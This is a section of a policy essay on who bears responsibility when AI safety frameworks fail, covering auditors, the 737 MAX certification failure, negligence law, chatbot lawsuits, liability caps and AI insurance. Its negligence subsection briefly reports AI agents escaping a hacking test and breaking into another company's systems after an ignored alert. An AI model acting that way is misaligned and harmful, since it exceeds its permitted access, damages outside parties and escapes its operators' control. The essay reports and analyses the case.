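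Additional auditors, like the three safety valves in one hall, don't help much if the same fault can affect them all. A second auditor with its own tests and different blind spots might catch 8 in 10 of the cases the first one missed, reducing 2 misses to 0.4. If it only reads the first auditor's report, the number stays at 2.

All these figures apply only if somebody acts on the auditor's finding before the release. The annual audit in Illinois will often come too late for that, though it might still lead the developer to withdraw a model or correct its methods before releasing the next one.

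### What the regulator of the 737 MAX did not know

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose of the aircraft down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft and had the power to keep it on the ground. But under a long-standing American practice, it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

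Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction of MCAS and respond correctly within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. According to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

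The FAA assumed that Boeing would tell it about anything important. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

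Foreign aviation authorities and airlines relied on these two in turn. The authorities largely accepted the American certificate, and the airlines trained their pilots from manuals that did not explain MCAS. A manufacturer, a national regulator, a foreign regulator and an airline might have seemed to a passenger to be separate checks on the aircraft, but most of them, like the auditor that catches only 2 cases in 10, were relying on the same analysis of this danger by Boeing.

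The comparison with AI auditors has limits. The people who checked Boeing's work for the FAA were Boeing employees, so an outside firm in Illinois should be more independent. But the FAA also had far more power than that firm. Khan noted that Anthropic has proposed FAA-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The 737 MAX shows that this power is of little use against a danger the regulator hasn't understood.

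How much a developer can rely on its auditor's approval depends on what the auditor saw. If the developer handed over its worrying results as well as its good ones, and the auditor ran its own tests before approving the model, the approval is real evidence that the developer took care. A developer that withheld a bad result can't cite the approval, because that result might have changed the auditor's mind. The developer may have answered every question truthfully and still have had a duty to disclose evidence that nobody thought to request.

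A defender of the disaggregated position can say that Boeing had the simulator result and should have acted on it whatever the FAA did. A holist can reply that inspecting the FAA's procedures or an airline's training records alone might have found little wrong, because the failure was that organisations did not pass information on to each other. The first argument establishes what Boeing owed its passengers, and the second explains why those passengers had less protection than the number of institutions suggested. The second also shows why someone should be responsible for checking what information the institutions share.

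The RAISE Act explicitly does not prevent a large developer from asserting that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm. That defence is fair for a developer whose customer deliberately removed a safeguard, but it would be a poor one for a developer whose auditor had only repeated the developer's own tests.

### Keeping one's word and being safe

Suppose company A's framework allows the release of a model that gives a novice up to a 10% chance of making a dangerous pathogen, while company B's framework sets the limit at 1%. Company A releases a model at 9% and receives a clean audit. Company B releases one at 2% by mistake, and its auditor reports a deviation. Because each company is audited against its own framework, the attorney general may seek a fine against company B even though it released the safer model.

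Illinois, New York and California all penalise a company for breaking its own framework but let the company write it, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A firm promise to pause creates a legal risk that a promise to "consider" a pause mostly avoids. Stelling and colleagues had found plenty of such wording before these laws applied. A company can also weaken its framework, though New York and Illinois require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so either law would have allowed the change.

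An Illinois audit can still show more than whether a company followed its own framework. The Act requires every framework to cover ten subjects, including the risks from models that the company uses only internally, so a company that leaves out those risks breaks the law even if it follows its framework perfectly. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with this rule, an auditor has to compare the company's public claims about its models with the evidence. The required assessment of internal controls could also have revealed a weakness like the one at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alert.

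The public cannot learn from any of this whether the company's limit is low enough. For this reason, ARI separated checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework meets minimum standards set by the government. Accredited private firms can help with the first, but in ARI's plan officials never delegate the second because it shapes public policy. The plan would also stop the government from lowering the required margin of safety from one cycle to the next, so developers could not quietly retreat from their commitments.

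Khan made a related criticism of OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal law, which includes an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Such an audit checks whether a laboratory follows its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. Khan suggested that a regulator receive the full reports in confidence and that somebody have the authority to settle disputes over what a company may remove. Khan also thought that, with only about five laboratories to examine, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

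California may eventually allow a stricter kind of audit. A July 2026 analysis of SB 813 for the California State Assembly defined a covered audit as either a check on compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". If that standard set real limits, an auditor could find that a developer had kept every promise in its framework but that the framework was still too weak. Khan observed that there are still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Until such methods exist, an auditor judging whether a model is safe enough has to rely on its own judgement or the developer's.

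## Courts and insurers: who pays when a framework fails

An auditor tries to find a developer's mistakes before they hurt anyone. Courts usually become involved afterwards, when an injured person seeks compensation, which an insurer may end up paying. The fear of having to pay compensation can also make a developer more careful in advance, but liability beyond what it could pay gives it no further reason to take care.

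### How a negligence claim works

A company can be liable for careless work even where there is no AI law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone in the United States has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Judges have developed this duty case by case, separately in each state.

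One of their invented examples was a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Two years later, OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to show four things:

1. Duty: OpenAI owed it reasonable care. This is probably the easiest step, because a test of hacking ability with the safeguards turned off foreseeably endangers other companies' systems.
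2. Breach: OpenAI did not take that care. Hugging Face could point to the alert on 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue.
3. Causation: the carelessness led to the harm. The two companies' records connect the agents to the attack, but Hugging Face would also have to show that a careful response to the alert would have prevented it.
4. Harm: Hugging Face suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Courts compensate physical injuries and damaged property more readily than purely financial losses, so the cost of investigating a break-in could be disputed.

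Most victims would have much less evidence. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. If the victim does find out, the developer can argue that the criminal was responsible. American courts now tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a developer whose own safety framework lists cyberattacks as a danger would struggle to claim that one was. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and they could treat AI developers the same way.

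Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but noted that judges are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities.

### How a voluntary framework gains legal force

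Courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and safety frameworks can show what those standards are. Most published frameworks set capability thresholds, for example, so a large developer that set none might have to explain to a jury why it omitted a precaution its competitors take. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argued in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way, even without a law requiring them.

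A company that follows common industry practice can still be found negligent. In a 1932 American case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugboats commonly lacked one. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a court could find it unreasonable for a company not to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, even though several frameworks contain no promise to do so.

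Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, later turned the idea into a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would halve a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. It would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, so a careful company would run it.

Few judges and jurors know which tests a careful AI developer would run, and developers' own safety frameworks give them a starting point. Courts can in turn award damages when a developer breaks a promise that nobody else enforces. The careful developer in the opening case has no regulator or auditor, but its framework may already have some legal weight if its country has working courts.

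A court's expectations of one developer therefore depend partly on what other developers do. If every company weakened its framework, the industry standard would fall too, and an injured person would have to rely on the reasoning in the tugboat case. But each developer still owes its own duty of care to strangers, whether or not any other institution does its job.

Negligence law can also discourage developers from investigating and recording risks, because a record of a worrying test result is evidence that they knew about a danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so as evidence of care. Strict liability would also help, because a company that pays whether or not it was careless gains less from not knowing about the risks.

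### Two lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including negligence, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent. Courts produce new rules slowly because such settlements are common. Van der Merwe and colleagues observed that the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

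The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that the company had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model. They later added to the complaint that OpenAI had loosened its written rules on how its models should respond when users talk about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyers used the company's own rules, and its changes to them, as evidence of carelessness, and a lawyer could use a safety framework in the same way.

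Each lawsuit concerns harm to one user, and saved conversations show what the chatbot wrote. The cases are little help in predicting how a court would handle a catastrophe with thousands of victims who had never used the product.

European law is moving towards strict liability for such products. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This partly makes up for the AI Act, which does little for victims.

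### When the damage is greater than the company

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court might order.

Now suppose that a precaution costing $300 million would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $50 million in expected payments. A company that cared only about money would not take the precaution, even if it were certain to lose every lawsuit after a disaster.

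The incentive may be weaker still. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair or harmful to society, and a lawsuit can take years or decades. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that liability should support regulation but cannot replace it.

More money would solve only part of the problem. A court can order a company to pay a dead person's family, but it can't compensate the person who died, and a catastrophe that killed whole families might leave few people to make a claim.

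### How an insurer could act as a regulator

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by inspecting its customers, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover reckless ones and making every customer pay part of each loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout's employer insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, although it did not fund the research.

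Trout's model starts with how far other pressures have already pushed a company below the ideal level of care. Suppose the ideal level is 100, but competition has reduced a developer's care to 60. Buying insurance reduces it further, to 45. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then add 35, the developer ends up at 80, and insurance has made it safer. If they add only 5, it ends up at 50, and insurance has made it more dangerous. If the developer had already been at 100, insurance could not have improved its conduct.

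Trout found several pressures of this kind in frontier AI. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results without paying for them. Companies are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and a young company may fear falling behind more than a lawsuit over an unlikely disaster. Technology founders also tend to be optimistic, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

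The companies also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. A careless AI developer could similarly damage all its competitors while bearing only part of the harm itself. Even if every developer meant well, having more of them would raise the chance that one misjudged a dangerous system and released it.

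Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be prioritized more. This evidence makes underinvestment plausible, but it doesn't measure how careful any company is or show that insurers would make companies more careful.

Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much, but many start-ups could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was seeking new funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg News report relayed by Reuters.

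This finding depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers can pay rather than how much damage AI might do. In the invented example, the company still could not pay for $1 trillion of damage, and insurance would barely change its incentives. At a 0.1% risk, a fair premium for an extra $20 billion of cover is $20 million a year. This would raise the company's expected cost from $100 million to $120 million, compared with $1 billion of expected harm. Insurance would have to reduce the largest risks mainly through the safety measures insurers demand, because the premium can reflect only a small part of the harm.

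### What insurers cover and what they exclude

In late 2025, according to Trout, insurance brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the harm that AI had caused so far, such as false information from a chatbot or a breach of copyright. Few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could still dispute a claim. Some insurers had begun to exclude AI explicitly, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Meanwhile, start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb were offering policies specifically for AI, which covered small and medium-sized accidents involving products.

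Catastrophes were almost entirely uninsured. Existing policies were almost certain to exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Most also limit the payment for a single mistake. If the limit is $5 million per mistake, the insurer pays no more than that even if one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits. The developer in the opening case has no insurance for the harm its systems might do, which seems to be normal for catastrophic harm even in rich countries.

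Insurers told Trout that if the law required cover for catastrophic AI risks, a few might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with at most $1.5 million for a typical cyber policy of that size. Trout expected hardly any insurer to offer much more than $500 million.

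### When insurers make their customers more careful

An insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages, whether or not the customer did anything dangerous. It can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by helping the customer win in court. Researchers have found that some cyber insurers provide lawyers who keep damaging findings secret, which reduces liability but can increase the risk of harm. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. Several other conditions also matter:

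| | Insurers likely to increase care | Insurers likely to do little or reduce care |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | A few large ones, which make inspections worthwhile | Many small ones on standard terms |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual, which its customers own together | A subsidiary of the developer, or a fund with fixed fees |
| Harm | Sudden accidents that are easy to trace | Deliberate misuse, or injuries that appear decades later |
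| Competition | One insurer, which keeps the benefits of its safety research | Many insurers, which copy one another's research and cut prices |

The evidence for insurers as regulators is mixed. In an American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. Insurance also seems to have reduced serious pollution accidents such as leaks from storage tanks. But some studies found that it made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution.

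Trout opposes a law that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of general AI cover, because insurers could exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout's alternative would apply only to the few leading developers, require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks and ban cover from a developer's own subsidiary. Since existing insurers would probably refuse to provide this cover, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the developers did not.

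A serious objection is that nobody knows how to price these risks. Trout replied that insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the effect of long lockdowns on business insurance in 2020, and an AI catastrophe could be either kind of danger.

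Even a crude insurance premium, based on a developer's size and the industries that use its models, could discourage the developer from deploying a model too widely, but it would not reward better safeguards. To reward them, the insurer would have to tell a careful company from a careless one, which requires the same scarce expertise that regulators and auditors need.

In a mutual, some of that expertise would come from the developers. Suppose five of them share a $2 billion loss equally. The one that caused it pays $400 million and the other four pay $1.6 billion between them, so each developer has a good reason to inspect the others beforehand. But all five would also benefit from weak standards and from keeping embarrassing findings private. American nuclear operators have faced both incentives for decades.

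### How nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance, a shared pool and a limit on liability. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), operators must first insure each nuclear plant site with the largest liability policy on the market, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, operators split the rest equally across all large reactors in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor. The federal regulation (eCFR) describes these payments as "deferred premium charges", because operators pay them only after an accident.

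Suppose a reactor accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's own insurance policy pays the first $500 million. If 95 reactors, about the current number, share the remaining $4.5 billion, their operators pay about $47 million per reactor, even if they are thousands of miles away and did nothing wrong.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, so victims would depend on Congress for any further compensation. The gap could be large. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then almost $70 billion.

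Sharing the cost did not immediately lead the operators to police one another. Congress introduced the shared pool in 1975, but as Trout noted, the operators created an effective body to regulate themselves only after Three Mile Island. The prospect of paying after a possible disaster may have been too remote to change their behaviour, though they also learned from the accident how much they had to lose. The industry's specialist liability insurer, which now employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants, already insured operators before the accident and did not prevent it.

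After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. Their mutual insurer requires them to be members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But it depends on a public regulator that can shut a plant down. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an option it would not have had without such a regulator.

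The operators' shared interests have also discouraged openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers that insured one another could likewise have reasons both to prevent accidents and to hide evidence when one happened.

The arrangement would also be harder to copy with only a few members. Five AI developers contributing $158 million each would raise $790 million, while the same contribution for each of 95 reactors raises about $15 billion. To match that, each developer would have to contribute about $3 billion. If the same flaw caused accidents at several developers at once, the companies meant to help pay would face claims of their own.

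### Whether a limit on liability makes companies careless

The usual objection to a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. If the company worth $100 billion never had to pay more than $16 billion, the most it could expect to pay for its 0.1% risk would fall from $100 million to $16 million. As Kierans and colleagues pointed out, a cap does not limit how much harm an accident can do.

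Trout replies that a high enough cap should have little effect on safety. A company that could lose $16 billion already has strong reasons to avoid an accident, and the threat of losing more may not change its behavior. A cap also makes insurance cheaper and easier to get. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the limit helped attract private investment in nuclear power.

The reply is strongest if the same precautions prevent both the $16 billion accident and the $1 trillion one. This may be roughly true of a reactor, where containing radioactive material prevents both small and large releases. It is less likely to be true of AI. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks may do nothing to stop it from helping someone start a pandemic. A developer with capped liability could reasonably invest in safeguards against cyberattacks and neglect those against pandemics,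 since the worst pandemic would cost it no more than a serious cyberattack.

American nuclear operators also need a licence, and inspectors can shut down their plants, so their safety does not depend on liability alone. A country that copied the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap for AI but had no AI regulator would weaken one of the few pressures on its developers. The Act's cap is also easier to defend than a limit that exists only because a company would run out of money, since elected legislators set the cap and can raise it.

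### Whether a developer may take a risk it cannot pay for

Some philosophers of law, such as Ernest Weinrib, think that the duty to compensate belongs to the wrongdoer. Weinrib argued that a wrong connects the person who did it with the person who suffered it, and that the first owes repair to the second. This supports judging a developer's commitments on their own. On this view, a developer that could never pay for the harm it might cause is like an uninsured driver. It must set money aside, buy insurance or reduce its risk, and if it can do none of these, it should not take the risk.

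New Zealand offers a good counterexample to the view that a developer's safety commitments should be judged alone. Since 1974, a public scheme there has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in exchange injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. A careless driver may never personally pay the person he injures, but if the scheme has fully covered her treatment and lost wages, it is hard to see what financial claim she still has. By the same reasoning, a developer may take a risk it could not pay for alone if an adequate fund would pay.

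The holist position is more convincing here, since people who couldn't pay for a crash themselves are still allowed to drive if they have insurance. But in the opening case nobody would pay, so under both positions the developer has to arrange some way to cover the harm.

They can still disagree about a developer that has tried everything and still can't find an insurer. A holist might blame the regime and let the developer continue. But whoever is to blame, the farmer whom five developers endanger would go uncompensated, and the insurers' refusal suggests that the risk is very large or poorly understood. That is a reason for the developer to be more cautious.

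Even a good system of courts and insurers could not compensate people for the largest harms. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to need, so a $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it. A government could borrow more, but that would help only with losses that money can repair. The demand for compensation still matters, because people have a stronger claim to be protected from a harm that nobody could repair, and a developer should accept a much lower chance of causing it. A developer with a $2 billion insurance policy may be justified in worrying somewhat less about a cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of equipment, but the policy doesn't justify accepting a higher risk of a pandemic.
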